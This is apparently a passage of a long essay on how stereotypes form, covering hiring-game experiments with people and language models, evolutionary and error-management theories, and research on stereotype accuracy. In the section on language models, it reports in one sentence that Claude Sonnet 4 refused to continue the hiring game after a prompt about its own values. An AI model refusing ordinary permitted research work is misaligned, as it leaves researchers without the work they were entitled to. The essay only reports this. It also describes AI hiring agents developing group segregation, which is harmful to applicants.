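Psychologists have found that stereotypes about real groups vary along two dimensions: warmth, which covers friendliness and trustworthiness, and competence. Americans, for instance, tend to stereotype Russians as competent but untrustworthy and Native Americans as friendly but not competent. A simple tally of good and bad experiences can't produce such mixtures. *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence* (Bai, Griffiths and Fiske, 2024), a follow-up by the same researchers, shows how they could arise.

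Participants in this game advised the mayor of Toma City on hiring. For each vacancy in a series covering 20 real jobs, they recommended a member of one of the four groups and immediately learned whether the hire had worked out. They didn't know that every group succeeded 90 percent of the time in every job. The jobs differed in how much status and trust people attach to them. Doctors rank high on both, lawyers have high status but little trust, childcare aides have low status but high trust, and janitors rank low on both.

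Experience with one job now affects decisions about others. A participant who recommends a Tufa as a doctor and sees the hire fail may also avoid recommending Tufas as veterinarians, because the jobs seem alike. If a Reku does well as a custodian, the participant may recommend a Reku for the next dishwasher opening. Generalizing this way makes efficient use of limited information, but it sorts the groups into different kinds of work.

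Among the study's 1,310 participants, those who made their own recommendations spread the groups across jobs much less evenly than those who watched the mayor choose at random, and they later rated the groups as differing more in trustworthiness and competence. One participant mostly sent Aimas to jobs like doctor and then described them as warm and competent. The same participant mostly sent Tufas to jobs like lawyer and described them as competent but cold, sent Wekis to jobs like childcare aide and described them as warm but incompetent, and sent Rekus to jobs like janitor and described them as neither warm nor competent. Nine in ten Rekus would have succeeded at any job in the city, but the participant judged them by the low standing of the jobs they had been given.

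Few participants produced such a neat pattern, and Bai and colleagues report large differences between individuals. They also warn that online workers may not behave like the managers or immigration officers who make such decisions.

### Language models in the hiring game

Employers increasingly use large language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to respond to written requests, to help screen applicants. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had such models play the same hiring game. They gave each model a description of Toma City, then 40 vacancies one at a time, each with one applicant from every group. After each choice, they told the model the result. They ran the game 30 times for each model and prompt style.

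They scored segregation with a stratification index based on entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread. A group spread evenly across the four job types has an entropy of 2, and a group confined to one type has an entropy of 0. The index is 2 minus the average entropy of the four groups, so it is 0 when every group is spread evenly and 2 when each group works in only one job type. Random hiring scores slightly above 0 because, with only 40 hires, chance leaves some groups unevenly spread.

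| Who made the hires | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| Human participants | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B, reasoning in writing first | 0.89 |
| Average of the leading models tested | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Wu and colleagues tested whether the models already associated these made-up names with certain jobs by offering them one vacancy at a time with no history, and found almost no link. The pattern in the game also changed from one run to the next, about as much as it varied between human participants. When the researchers replaced the invented groups with White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants, and used jobs that Americans stereotypically link to each, two models segregated applicants heavily and in much the same way in every run. That consistency suggests these stereotypes came from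 training data, which is a separate problem from the stereotypes that models develop during the game.

Newer and larger models segregated applicants more than their predecessors did. Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly, had a segregation score more than eight times that of the older and smaller Claude 3 Haiku. Newer and larger models looked fairer on a standard social bias test that asks single questions, but the models that looked fairer there tended to segregate more in the hiring game. According to Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem*, more capable models still segregated more when the researchers tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, the newest models they tried.

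Most of the leading models segregated slightly less when prompted to write out their reasoning before answering, but the drop was often too small to distinguish from chance. The two models trained to reason, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, both segregated far more than people did. Wu and colleagues suggest that better models draw more precise inferences from past results, so a few early successes influence their later choices more.

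Since all groups are equally good, a model that always sends Wekis to clean floors earns as many points as one that hires at random. In a further test, groups had slightly different strengths, with a 90 percent success rate in their best type of job and 75 percent in their worst. After 40 rounds, the two models tested identified the best group for a job only 26 percent of the time, when guessing would have given 25 percent. Doubling the rounds to 80 didn't help. Poor exploration may not be the reason, because even a very careful observer would struggle to tell rates of 90 and 85 percent apart after so few hires.

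### Paying for exploration, or forcing it

If people form these stereotypes because they see a disadvantage in trying an unfamiliar group, lessening that disadvantage should reduce the stereotypes. Bai and colleagues tested three ways of lessening it on another 807 participants, some of whom played the original game for comparison.

- An exploration bonus paid participants extra for more varied hiring.
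- Lower success rates made every group much less likely to succeed, so that participants rarely had an early success to repeat.
- A random holdout, presented as a travel restriction, made two of the four groups unavailable most of the time.

All three methods made hiring more even. The bonus and the lower success rates each raised the entropy of choices by about 0.40, and the holdout raised it by 0.32. In the main experiment, entropy was 0.48 lower among participants who chose freely than among those who watched random choices, so each increase was at least two thirds the size of that gap. Participants also saw the groups as more alike in trustworthiness and competence, but these effects were weaker and less certain.

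None of these methods is easy to use in a real workplace. An employer can't make its jobs harder just to keep recruiters curious, and excluding applicants at random because of their group raises ethical problems. Bai and colleagues expect institutions to resist a bonus for diverse hiring. They suggest studying events that force people to explore, such as pandemic travel restrictions, to see whether stereotypes weaken afterwards.

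Wu and colleagues tried a wider set of remedies on the language models. Raising a model's "temperature", which controls how random its output is, significantly reduced segregation in only one of the four models with reported results. Removing the points from the game didn't help either. The models still averaged 1.13 when allocating refugees to cities and 1.26 when assigning conscripts to military units.

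In an artificial case where every applicant's chance of success was lowered to 10 percent, GPT-4o hired almost as evenly as if it had chosen at random. With more realistic rates, ranging from 6 to 87 percent depending on the job, its hiring became less even again, and its score rose to 0.82, or 0.60 if it reasoned in writing first.

Information about individuals helped more consistently. In the refugee task, adding each person's age and education lowered the index by 0.70 on average, while adding hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42. Relevant facts evidently give a model a better explanation than ethnicity for why one placement worked and another failed. But Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 still scored around 0.6 when given the relevant facts.

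The researchers also changed the instructions. They told models to be fair, said that the city values diversity, or said that the model itself values equality and fairness. Each change helped some models somewhat. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to continue after the statement about its own values.

A bonus for exploration worked far better. The first hire from a group into a type of job earned an extra point, the second half a point, the third a third of a point, and so on:

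bonus = 1 / (1 + number of earlier hires from that group into that type of job)

Nearly all the models then segregated less than random hiring does, and less than people given the same incentive. Gemini remained the exception. The size of the effect is not surprising, since the bonus rewards the same evenness that the index measures and is large at the start, when a new kind of hire can earn as much from the bonus as from success. The models responded much more to a concrete reward for spreading opportunities than to a general appeal to fairness, but this doesn't show that their beliefs about the groups became more accurate.

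The bonus reduced the number of successful hires when Wu and colleagues secretly made each group suited to a different type of job. An employer would have to know whether groups really differed before deciding how large to make the bonus, but employers can't learn this without enough exploration.

### What the game leaves out

In Toma City, the result of every hire is immediate and certain. A real employer may wait months to learn whether someone is good at a job, and a manager's opinion of that person may itself be biased. Slow results could weaken the effect by giving an employer or a model fewer early successes to build on. They could also prolong it, because a wrong impression would last longer before anything contradicted it. No experiment described here varied the delay.

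Like the players in the game, employers never find out how the applicants they rejected would have done, so a group they have stopped hiring has no way to prove them wrong.

The basic game also shows the player only group membership and past results, whereas a real recruiter has a CV, references and an interview. The refugee task suggests that such information reduces segregation but doesn't always remove it. A screening tool with no record of earlier hires can't develop a new bias in this way, though it may still apply stereotypes from its training data. The risk of new bias grows when a system stores its past decisions and their results.

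Finally, the models in the game decide without human review. In a survey that the University of Washington researcher Kyra Wilson cites, 80 percent of organisations that use AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without such review. But reviewers may not correct much of the bias. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants chose among candidates with recommendations from an AI system. When the system favoured white candidates, the participants did too, and even when its bias was severe, their choices were only slightly less biased than its recommendations.

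## Why a tendency to stereotype might have evolved

The mechanisms described so far work within one person's lifetime, but the fourth claim in the account, that quick generalisation about groups once gave people an advantage, covers a much longer period. The claim could mean that the advantage came from sorting people into categories, from being wary of outsiders, or from holding particular stereotypes about particular groups.

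Researchers seriously defend the claims about sorting and wariness, but hardly any argue that evolution gave people their present beliefs about Mexicans or Catholics, since these groups are far too recent. Age and sex are a partial exception. Rauba (2026) sets out the argument in *Unconscious Bias from an Evolutionary Perspective*, a master's thesis that reviews the literature. Every ancestral group contained children, old people, men and women, and anyone who could tell at a glance who needed care or might be a rival had an advantage. This explains why people notice age and sex so readily, but not why a recruiter believes that women make worse engineers.

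### When sorting people into groups pays

An essay on the website ProSocial World compares people with chimpanzees. A female chimpanzee who meets an unknown male can predict little about him except that he is dangerous. Chimpanzee groups have different customs, such as how they use tools to get food, but as far as researchers know, chimpanzees carry no marks that identify their group.

Human groups often differ in visible ways. In southern Peru, women from the lake area wear sashes with woven animals, while women further inland wear black clothes with bright embroidery. Customs also tend to occur together. In Sumatra, Batak-speaking women traditionally moved to live near their husband's family and could not inherit, and most Batak are Christian. Among the neighbouring Minangkabau, couples more often lived near the wife's family, women could inherit, and most people are Muslim. A trader who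 recognised a stranger's language could therefore guess a good deal about the stranger's family, property and religion.

Categorising people is useful when group membership is easy to detect and predicts several useful things at once. Both conditions may have existed for a long time. By the Middle Stone Age, people were using obsidian, a volcanic glass, from 200 kilometres away, which suggests that they traded across group boundaries. On this argument, stereotypes are useful because they are roughly accurate. Wariness of outsiders needs a different explanation, because it could be useful even when most outsiders are harmless.

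### Error management

The psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss proposed error management theory in 2000. A person judging an uncertain situation can make two kinds of mistake, a false alarm or a miss, and one often does much more harm than the other. Engineers make smoke detectors oversensitive because a missed fire can kill, while an alarm set off by burnt toast is only a nuisance. Haselton and Buss argued that natural selection biased some human judgements in the same way.

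Suppose that someone meets a stranger who is dangerous with probability p. Avoiding a harmless stranger costs F (the false alarm), and approaching a dangerous one costs M (the miss). The average cost of avoiding is (1 − p) × F, because avoidance is a mistake only when the stranger is harmless. The average cost of approaching is p × M. Avoiding is cheaper when (1 − p) × F is less than p × M, which rearranges to

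p > F / (F + M)

Avoiding a harmless stranger is a false alarm, and approaching a dangerous one is a miss. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, people should avoid only strangers who are more likely than not to be dangerous. If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, they should avoid anyone with more than a 1 percent chance of being dangerous. Suppose that 2 percent of strangers are dangerous and that each false alarm does 1 unit of harm. Avoiding 100 strangers would then do 98 units of harm, and approaching them all would do 198. Avoiding them does less harm, although 98 of the 100 are harmless.

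Even a modest difference in harm between the two errors lowers the threshold considerably. If a miss does three times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold falls from 50 to 25 percent, and if it does ten times as much, the threshold falls to about 9 percent.

*The Paranoid Optimist* (Haselton and Nettle, 2006) applies the same reasoning to an animal that sees something long and thin in the grass. Sticks are nine times as common as snakes in this example, and a needless retreat costs 1. If a bite costs 50, the animal should retreat unless a stick is more than five times as likely as a snake to look like what it sees. If a bite costs no more than a retreat, the animal should stay put until the evidence strongly favours a snake. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the costs, and the theory doesn't imply that people should always fear the worst.

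Haselton and Nettle extend this argument to groups. Failing to notice that a member of a rival group was hostile could be fatal, while wrongly suspecting him did little harm. Wrongly suspecting a member of one's own group could start a damaging quarrel. They therefore predict that people will be quicker to see hostility in outsiders than in insiders. As evidence, they cite experiments by Mark Schaller and colleagues, in which darkness strengthened stereotypes of ethnic groups as violent but had little effect on stereotypes of them as lazy or ignorant. A general increase in prejudice would have strengthened both kinds of stereotype, though the experiments don't explain how participants came to associate a particular group with violence.

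Haselton and Nettle give the same explanation for why people avoid the sick. People keep their distance from someone with AIDS even when they know that mere contact doesn't transmit it. Other researchers believe that an oversensitive defence against infection also contributes to prejudice against people who are disabled, obese or old, because the defence responds to any unusual appearance.

Johnson (2013) reports that researchers in several disciplines arrived at the idea of error management independently, and regards such biases as a general feature of life. Whether the idea applies to human strangers depends heavily on how much people lose through a false alarm. An avoided stranger might have been a trading partner, an ally or a mate. If the loss from avoiding a harmless person is 10 instead of 1, the threshold for avoidance rises from 1 percent to about 9 percent, and approaching is the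 better choice at a 2 percent risk. As in the Toma City game, someone who stays away from a group also never discovers that it is safer than they thought. Nobody knows how large these losses were in the distant past.

### Cautious action and false belief

The person in the example avoids every stranger while knowing that 98 in 100 are harmless. Avoidance is the better policy even with an accurate belief, so the argument doesn't explain why anyone would hold an inaccurate one. This is McKay and Efferson's main objection in *The Subtleties of Error Management* (2010). Their example is a film star who knows that 2 percent of women would welcome his advances and who needs only a 1 percent chance to make an approach worthwhile. He approaches every woman he meets, and 98 percent rebuff him, but his belief about his chances is accurate.

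McKay and Efferson trace the confusion to Haselton and Nettle's definition of adopting a belief, which includes behaving as if it were true. By that definition, someone who carries an umbrella because there is a one-in-five chance of rain "believes" that it will rain. The theory can explain false beliefs only if we also assume that something prevents people from forming accurate ones. Perhaps brain circuits that weighed evidence perfectly would use too much energy. If people must be somewhat wrong, it would be better for them to err towards the less harmful mistake.

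Unless error management theory assumes that people overestimate the danger outsiders pose, it explains unequal treatment of outsiders better than it explains stereotypes, because a stereotype is a belief. That assumption is also hard to test, because researchers who record only what people do can't tell whether they misjudge the danger or judge it correctly and play safe.

McKay and Efferson also show how easily someone can misapply the theory. They imagine an airport guard who estimates that 99 percent of terrorists, and 20 percent of peaceful people, wear clothes that make them look Muslim. He gives extra screening to everyone dressed that way because such clothes are more typical of terrorists, but he overlooks how rare terrorists are. Even if one traveller in ten were a terrorist, a gross overestimate, only about 35 percent of the travellers he picks out would be terrorists. If one in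 a million were, only about five in every million he picks out would be terrorists.

The guard might reply that a bombing is so terrible that even this tiny chance justifies a search. By the formula, the search would be justified if the loss from missing a terrorist were about 200,000 times the loss from a needless search. But the answer depends on whose losses the formula counts. In an evolutionary argument, F is the loss to the person who does the avoiding. The guard loses a few minutes by searching a harmless traveller, and the traveller bears most of the remaining loss.

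### Race as a sign of alliance

To be wary of outsiders, people need some way of telling who is an outsider. People today often go by race, and earlier research suggested that they register a stranger's race automatically, along with sex and age. Kurzban, Tooby and Cosmides (2001) argued in *Can race be erased?* that evolution could not have produced a special capacity for noticing race. Ancestral hunter-gatherers travelled on foot and seldom moved their homes more than 40 miles, so they would almost never have met anyone from a population distant enough to look like another race.

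Our ancestors needed to know who was allied with whom, both between neighbouring bands and within their own. Kurzban and colleagues proposed that people track alliances using any noticeable feature that predicts them, such as dress, accent or manner. In a society where people of different races live apart and take different sides, skin colour becomes one of these features. The tendency to categorise people by race would then be a by-product of an ability that evolved to track alliances. If so, people should pay less attention to race when it no longer predicts who is on whose side.

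To test this, the researchers looked at memory mistakes. Students saw photographs of eight young men from two basketball teams that had been in a fight. Each man made three hostile remarks, which appeared one at a time beside his photograph. In a surprise test, the students then had to match each remark to the man who had made it. A student who sorts people by race will more often confuse two men of the same race than a Black man with a white one, and a student who sorts by team will more often confuse teammates than opponents. Each team had two Black and two white players, so students couldn't use race to tell which team a man was on.

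The researchers measured this sorting on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (the maximum). When all the men wore the same colour and only their remarks revealed their teams, sorting by race scored 0.67 and sorting by team 0.31. When each team had its own shirt colour, sorting by race fell to 0.49 and sorting by team rose to 0.79. When the experiment was repeated with new photographs, the coloured shirts reduced sorting by race from 0.57 to 0.15, which was indistinguishable from zero. The students had watched the argument for less than four minutes. When the teams mixed men and women instead, sorting by sex stayed high, at 0.91 without the coloured shirts and 0.84 with them.

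Voorspoels, Bartlema and Vanpaemel (2014), in *Can race really be erased?*, repeated the race experiment after publishing their methods and criteria for success in advance, and again found that sorting by race declined. But repeating the experiment could not correct any flaw in its design. Pietraszewski (2021), in *The correct way to test the hypothesis*, pointed out that race was unrelated to team in both versions of the experiment, which differed only in the shirts, so the comparison measured the effect of shirt colour. Nobody had measured how strongly the students sorted by race when there were no teams. The original study had also used a faulty method of correcting for chance errors.

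Pietraszewski ran the missing comparison with 396 students. In the baseline, the photographs and shirt colours were the same and the remarks were equally hostile, but nothing indicated that the speakers belonged to teams.

| What students saw | Sorting by race | Sorting by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile remarks, no teams | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Football teams, shirt colours hidden during the memory test | 0.53 | 0.82 |
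| Basketball teams, shirt colours hidden during the memory test | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Basketball teams, shirt colours visible during the memory test | −0.07 | 0.62 |

Sorting by race fell much more than sorting by sex in every condition. The last row probably overstates the effect, because students who could see the shirts during the test could match a remark to a team without remembering the speaker. The true effect probably lies between that row and the ones above it.

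The effect doesn't depend on conflict. In *The Content of Our Cooperation, Not the Color of Our Skin*, Pietraszewski, Cosmides and Tooby (2014) replaced the rival teams with two charity groups. Everyone wore a grey shirt, so students could tell the groups apart only by what members said about their work. Students sorted people by race less, and sometimes not at all, but their sorting by sex did not change.

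These experiments are the best evidence for any part of the evolutionary argument, because the theory predicted a result that earlier researchers had tried and failed to produce. But they measure only how people group others in memory, not what people believe about the groups or how they treat them. Pietraszewski notes that researchers already knew how to reduce racial stereotyping but had not managed to reduce the sorting itself. The experiments also did not test whether the students went back to sorting by race after they left the laboratory.

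Rauba describes another theory in which people use race as a proxy. They may use it to guess whether someone grew up in a harsh, unpredictable environment or a safe one, since such conditions affect how people behave and racial groups often live in unequal conditions. In both theories, race matters to people because of how their society is organised.

### Models in which favouring one's own group spreads

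People favour their own side even when an experimenter assigns them to groups at random, and keeping track of alliances doesn't explain why. In 2006 Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod published a computer model in which such favouritism evolves among simple agents. The agents live on a grid of 50 by 50 squares, and each carries one of four visible tags. In each round, an agent can help each of its neighbours. Helping lowers the helper's chance of reproducing by one percentage point and raises the neighbour's by three. Offspring appear in an empty square next to their parent and almost always inherit its tag and its rule for whom to help.

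There are four possible rules. Over the last 100 of 2,000 rounds, the population divided as follows.

| Rule | Helps agents with its own tag? | Helps agents with other tags? | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnocentric | Yes | No | 75% |
| Humanitarian | Yes | Yes | 15% |
| Selfish | No | No | 8% |
| Traitorous | No | Yes | 2% |

Later runs of the model showed how this happens. Humanitarians compete well with ethnocentrics for about 300 rounds, while there is still empty space. Once the grid fills up, clusters with different tags meet. Ethnocentrics at a border then accept help from humanitarians and give none back, so they leave more offspring. In runs without the ethnocentric rule, humanitarians made up more than 80 percent of the population.

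The agents have no beliefs and feel no hostility, so the model concerns favouritism, not stereotypes. Offspring in the model also stay next to their parents, which may not be true of real groups. Neighbours with the same tag are therefore usually close relatives, and helping them spreads the helper's own rule. Bausch (2015), in *The Geography of Ethnocentrism*, found that more cooperation evolves when the model has no groups. Favouring one's own group can spread in the model, but cooperation doesn't depend on it. Bausch also found that the original results are sensitive to the model's assumptions about geography.

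### Judging strangers by their group's record

Stewart and Raihani (2023), in *Group reciprocity and the evolution of stereotyping*, built a model that comes closer to stereotyping. People in it meet repeatedly and decide whether to help each other. Helping costs C and gives the other person a larger benefit, B. Each person knows a small circle of others individually and judges them by their own past behaviour. Everyone else is a member of some group, and people judge them by the average behaviour of that group. The probability of helping a member of a group is

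p = s × (k / n) + r

In this formula, n is the number of group members the person deals with, and k is the number of them who helped in the previous round. The baseline r is the chance that the person helps when nobody in the group did, and s is how strongly the person responds to the group's record. For example, someone with r = 0.2 and s = 0.8 who received help from five out of ten members will help any member in the next round with probability 0.6, including the five who didn't help, because this person doesn't keep track of who helped.

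People in the model copy the strategies of those who do better, so the evolution is cultural rather than genetic. Stewart and Raihani call a stereotype warm, or positive, if people help members of the group more than half the time.

Warm stereotypes survive only when n, the number of group members a person actually deals with, is small. When the benefit of help is 20 times its cost, they last for n up to about 50, and when the benefit is five times the cost, up to about 10. The equation suggests that this is because each member's chance of receiving help falls by s / n when one member stops helping. A selfish member suffers half of the penalty when n is two but only a fiftieth when n is 50, and the others suffer the rest. As n grows, refusing to help becomes more tempting, and more people do it. A group of millions can still have a warm stereotype among people who each meet a few of its members.

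A strategy can also be pessimistic, meaning it gives a group less help than the group's record deserves. Stewart and Raihani find that pessimism often appears while cooperation is still high, so people may keep helping members of a group they already judge too harshly.

The model then lets the size of the personal circle and the number of groups change. Knowing people individually takes more memory than knowing their groups, and the outcome depends on how much of a burden that memory is.

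- When it is very cheap, everyone is judged as an individual and there is no real stereotyping.
- As the cost rises, personal circles shrink and people lump others into fewer, larger groups.
- When it is very expensive, personal circles disappear and everyone judges everyone else by a few crude categories.

Raising the benefit of cooperation has much the same effect as making memory more demanding. When help is very valuable, cooperation survives even between people who know only each other's groups, so there is less reason to learn about individuals.

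Stewart and Raihani then simulated an economic shock by cutting the benefit of help from five times its cost to two and a half times, while keeping people's circles and categories fixed. Help became less common, and at middling memory costs warm stereotypes turned cold, although nobody's character had changed. People were still using broad categories that had worked in better times. Cooperation might recover if they could redraw their circles and categories, so Stewart and Raihani suggest helping people adapt how they stereotype instead of trying to stop them from stereotyping.

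This fits the familiar idea that hardship turns groups against each other, but Stewart and Raihani did not test their model against data from real crises. The model also assumes that groups don't differ in competence and that people rely mainly on their own experience. When they let people draw on everyone's experience, as happens with real stereotypes, the stereotypes became colder.

### Objections to the evolutionary accounts

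Each of these models shows that a tendency could have spread under certain conditions. To show that it did spread, researchers would need to know what conditions our ancestors lived in. Rauba relies on the philosopher David Buller, who argues that none of the usual sources can supply this information.

To work out what problems shaped the human mind, some researchers start from how it works today. That is circular if they then use those problems to explain how the mind works. Others study living hunter-gatherers, but these peoples have long had contact with the rest of the world, and they differ so much in marriage and diet that it is unclear which of them resembles our ancestors. Others look to chimpanzees, but their line separated from ours five to seven million years ago and has kept evolving. Even if researchers knew what problems our ancestors faced, they couldn't assume that a solution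 to each one evolved. Night vision, for example, would have helped early humans greatly, but they never acquired it.

This is a strong objection to explanations that only fit what we already know. It is weaker against the coalition account, whose supporters derived a new prediction from their guess about the past and tested it on living people. The result would still be informative if the guess were wrong.

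A related objection is that stereotyping may be a by-product of general abilities to learn from experience, group similar things and predict what will happen next, with no special mechanism behind it. Rauba finds this more plausible than a set of separate mental devices for race, age and disease. Earlier sections give it some support, since ordinary learning was enough to create stereotypes about groups known only by a letter or an invented name. It could also explain the basketball results, because a general learner would stop using race when race didn't help, but might go on using sex because a lifetime of experience has made it a more useful guide. The experiments are much stronger evidence against a fixed mechanism for noticing race than for a special one for noticing alliances.

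Cultural learning is another rival explanation. People copy successful neighbours, imitate what they don't understand and adopt the views of those they want to please. These habits spread beliefs about groups, including false ones, among people who have never met a member. ProSocial World's essay gives the example of crime in the United States. Most Americans believed it was rising during long periods when it was falling, and researchers suspect the news was partly responsible. The cultural and evolutionary explanations could both be true, since the habit of copying may itself have evolved. Some evidence also suggests that culture builds on an inherited starting point, because children use language to make predictions about new people even in places where adults do not.

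The groups people stereotype today don't resemble those in which the tendency is supposed to have evolved. A stranger's dialect once identified a neighbouring group with its own customs. In a modern city, someone's race or accent may reveal little about their values, and each person belongs to many overlapping groups. If people inherited a readiness to treat such marks as informative, they will now often apply it where it misleads them. This is the strongest reason to think that the same tendency could have been useful once and cause errors today, but the argument assumes that it was useful in the past.

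### Why an evolved origin neither justifies a bias nor fixes it

Natural selection favours traits that leave more descendants, even if they produce false beliefs or unfair treatment, so a bias is not reasonable or excusable just because it evolved. In the example with a threshold of 1 percent, avoidance benefits the person who avoids, but 98 harmless people lose out, and the formula gives no weight to their loss. A tendency that once helped may also not help now. Biologists distinguish an adaptation, which is a trait that spread because it helped in the past, from an adaptive trait, which helps in the present, and a trait can be either without being the other.

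An evolved bias can still change, because the effects of genes depend on the environment. Rauba gives the example of two tomato plants grown from identical seeds, one in dry soil and the other in rich soil, which reach different heights and bear different fruit. Human height rose greatly in the twentieth century because living conditions improved, without any relevant change in genes. An inherited tendency to look for allies could likewise lead people to notice race in one society and overlook it in another.

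If the coalition account is right, race should matter less to people wherever it stops predicting who lives, works and takes sides with whom. In a laboratory, watching mixed teams for a few minutes was enough to make race matter less, but outside the laboratory people also see neighbourhoods, schools and workplaces where race still predicts these things.

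## Whether stereotyping is an error, and of what kind

The account's third claim is that people apply their beliefs about groups too widely. But a true belief about a group can improve a guess about one of its members, and some psychologists think most common stereotypes are roughly true. Whether stereotyping is a cognitive bias therefore depends on what mistake, if any, the person is making. The recruiter from the opening example could be at fault in three ways.

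- The belief about the group is false. He thinks that women leave engineering jobs sooner than men, and in his industry they don't.
- The belief is true but misleads him about an individual. Women in his industry do leave slightly sooner on average, and he concludes that this applicant will, although she has spent six years with one employer.
- The prediction is sound, but acting on it is unfair. He has estimated her chance of leaving as well as anyone could, and he turns her down because of what other women have done.

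The philosopher Thomas Kelly argues in *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022) that a bias is a systematic departure from a norm, or standard of correctness. If he is right, anyone who calls a judgement biased should be able to name the norm it breaks. A false belief about a group breaks a norm of accuracy, and a careless conclusion about an individual breaks a norm of reasoning. A recruiter who makes a sound prediction breaks neither. If he is still biased, he must be breaking a norm of fairness, and better reasoning won't correct the bias.

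### Three hard cases

Suppose 10 in 100 young drivers and 5 in 100 older drivers crash each year, and each crash costs the insurer $10,000. To cover its expected costs, the insurer must charge young drivers $1,000 each and older drivers $500. It holds no false belief, and it doesn't predict that any particular young driver will crash. Even so, the 90 young drivers who don't crash pay twice as much as older drivers. The usual defence is that nobody can identify those 90 in advance, and that people pay both rates as they age.

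That defence fails for race, which people don't grow out of. In *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias*, Gendler (2011) describes experiments by Philip Tetlock and colleagues in which people judged whether insurers could charge more in high-risk neighbourhoods. Most accepted the practice until they learned that risk correlated with a neighbourhood's racial make-up. Many, especially liberals, then rejected it. The figures were as accurate as before, so these people were objecting to how they were used.

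A doctor's case is different because the patient benefits from an accurate prediction. With the medical test described earlier, slightly fewer than half of those who test positive are sick if 5 percent of their group have the disease, but only about 15 percent are sick if 1 percent of their group have it. A doctor who ignored the base rate, meaning how common the disease is in the patient's group, would misjudge one group or the other. But a doctor who dismissed a positive result because "people like her don't get this" would miss a sick patient about one time in seven. *The credence of statistical generalisations should not categorically license outright rational belief* (Ganya, 2024) makes a moral argument for this kind of caution in evidence-based medicine.

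A guard who follows a shopper because of race may commit all three faults. His belief about which group steals more may be false. Even if 2 percent of one group's shoppers stole and only 1 percent of another's, 98 of every 100 people he followed would be innocent, so he would be wrong to treat any of them as a thief. If he knew these odds and only watched them, he would still humiliate 98 innocent people to catch two thieves. He would also catch thieves only from the group he followed, so his records would seem to confirm his belief.

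### How a belief about a group stretches

Calling a stereotype "overgeneralised" is vague because sentences such as "Floridians are old", which linguists call generics, don't specify how many Floridians are old. *The Natural Probability Theory of Stereotypes* (Stegenga, 2024) distinguishes five things a generic can mean.

| Reading | When it is true | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | Every member has the trait | Dogs are mammals |
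| Absolute | Most members have it | Dogs have four legs |
| Relative | The trait is more common in the group than in a comparison group | Dogs give birth to live young |
| Unique capacity | Only members of the group have it | Dogs have canine transmissible cancer |
| Capacity | At least one member has it | Dogs are violent |

The relative reading uses the same ratio as R in the representativeness model. "Floridians are old" was true in this sense in 2010, when R was 1.33, but false in the absolute sense, since only 17 percent were 65 or over. Stegenga analyses overgeneralising as moving from a weak reading to a stronger one. This can happen within one person's thinking or between two people, when a speaker means "more often than others" and a listener hears "mostly".

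The psychologists Bian and Cimpian review several experiments with invented categories that show how easily this happens. People will agree that a kind of animal has a trait even when they know that few of its members have it. But when people hear only the general claim, such as "lorches have purple feathers", most assume that more than 90 percent have the trait. A claim based on slight evidence therefore sounds nearly universal to the next person. Such a claim can also survive contrary evidence. Four-year-olds who heard that "pagons" are friendly, and then met an unfriendly one, expected new pagons to be friendly as often as children who had not met it.

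People also tend to take a general claim about a group as a fact about its inner nature. Stegenga compares "Russians vote for a person whose first name is Vladimir" with "Russians have pale skin". The first depends on recent politics and the second on biology. "Russians are good ballet dancers" is more like the first, because it reflects Russian history and culture, but people often hear it as a claim about biology.

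Much of this evidence concerns imaginary animals. Cella, Marchak and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds* that researchers knew little about whether people also accept generics about human groups on slight evidence and then draw strong conclusions from them.

### The evidence that stereotypes track real differences

Many psychologists once defined stereotypes as false. The philosopher Erin Beeghly calls this a normative view. She contrasts it with a descriptive view, which defines a stereotype as a mental structure for handling complex social information that may be right or wrong. She sees little reason to define stereotypes as defective. The psychologist Lee Jussim argues that beliefs about groups can't all be false, because then it would be false both that two groups differ and that they don't.

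Researchers measure the accuracy of stereotypes by asking people to estimate something about a group, such as the share of Asian Americans who finish college, and comparing the answers with a benchmark such as census data. *Stereotype (In)Accuracy in Perceptions of Groups and Individuals* (Jussim, Crawford and Rubinstein, 2015) reviewed more than 50 such studies, examining how strongly estimates correlate with the facts and how far off they are. For studies whose benchmark matched the group in question, the table shows how often the correlation exceeded 0.50, a level that only about 5 percent of findings in social psychology reach.

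| Stereotypes about | Average of many people's estimates | One person's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 95% | 18% |
| Gender | 94% | 58% |
| Political affiliation | 100% | 33% |
| National character | 43% | no data |

The two columns differ so much because averaging cancels out individual mistakes. Jussim and colleagues suggest that the first column reflects the "wisdom of crowds". But a recruiter acts on his own beliefs, not on the average of many people's, so the second column is the relevant one for discrimination, and it shows much less accuracy for race.

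A later review by Alice Eagly and Judith Hall, which combined 57 studies on gender published between 1975 and 2021, found the same gap (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025, *Gender stereotypes are often accurate but vary in magnitude*). In 85 percent of 673 comparisons, people were right about whether men or women scored higher. The correlation between people's beliefs and the facts averaged 0.77 for groups of people and 0.54 for individuals.

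The size of the errors varies by subject.

- **Gender:** People overestimated differences in personality, behaviour and social attitudes. They underestimated differences in cognitive abilities, occupations and academic performance.
- **Race and ethnicity:** When people's estimates were wrong, they understated the differences more often than they overstated them.
- **Politics:** People usually know which side holds which view. The exaggeration described earlier typically amounts to at least half a standard deviation, and extreme partisans exaggerate most.
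- **National character:** Stereotypes have almost no correlation with how people in each country describe their own personalities.

The representativeness model implies that people exaggerate real differences, so it can explain the results for politics but not those for race or occupations. People may understate differences because they guess near the middle when unsure of a figure, which shrinks the gap between two groups. Jussim and colleagues suggest that some people understate differences because they want to be egalitarian. Whatever the reason, stereotypes do not always exaggerate real differences.

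### Disputes about measurement and benchmarks

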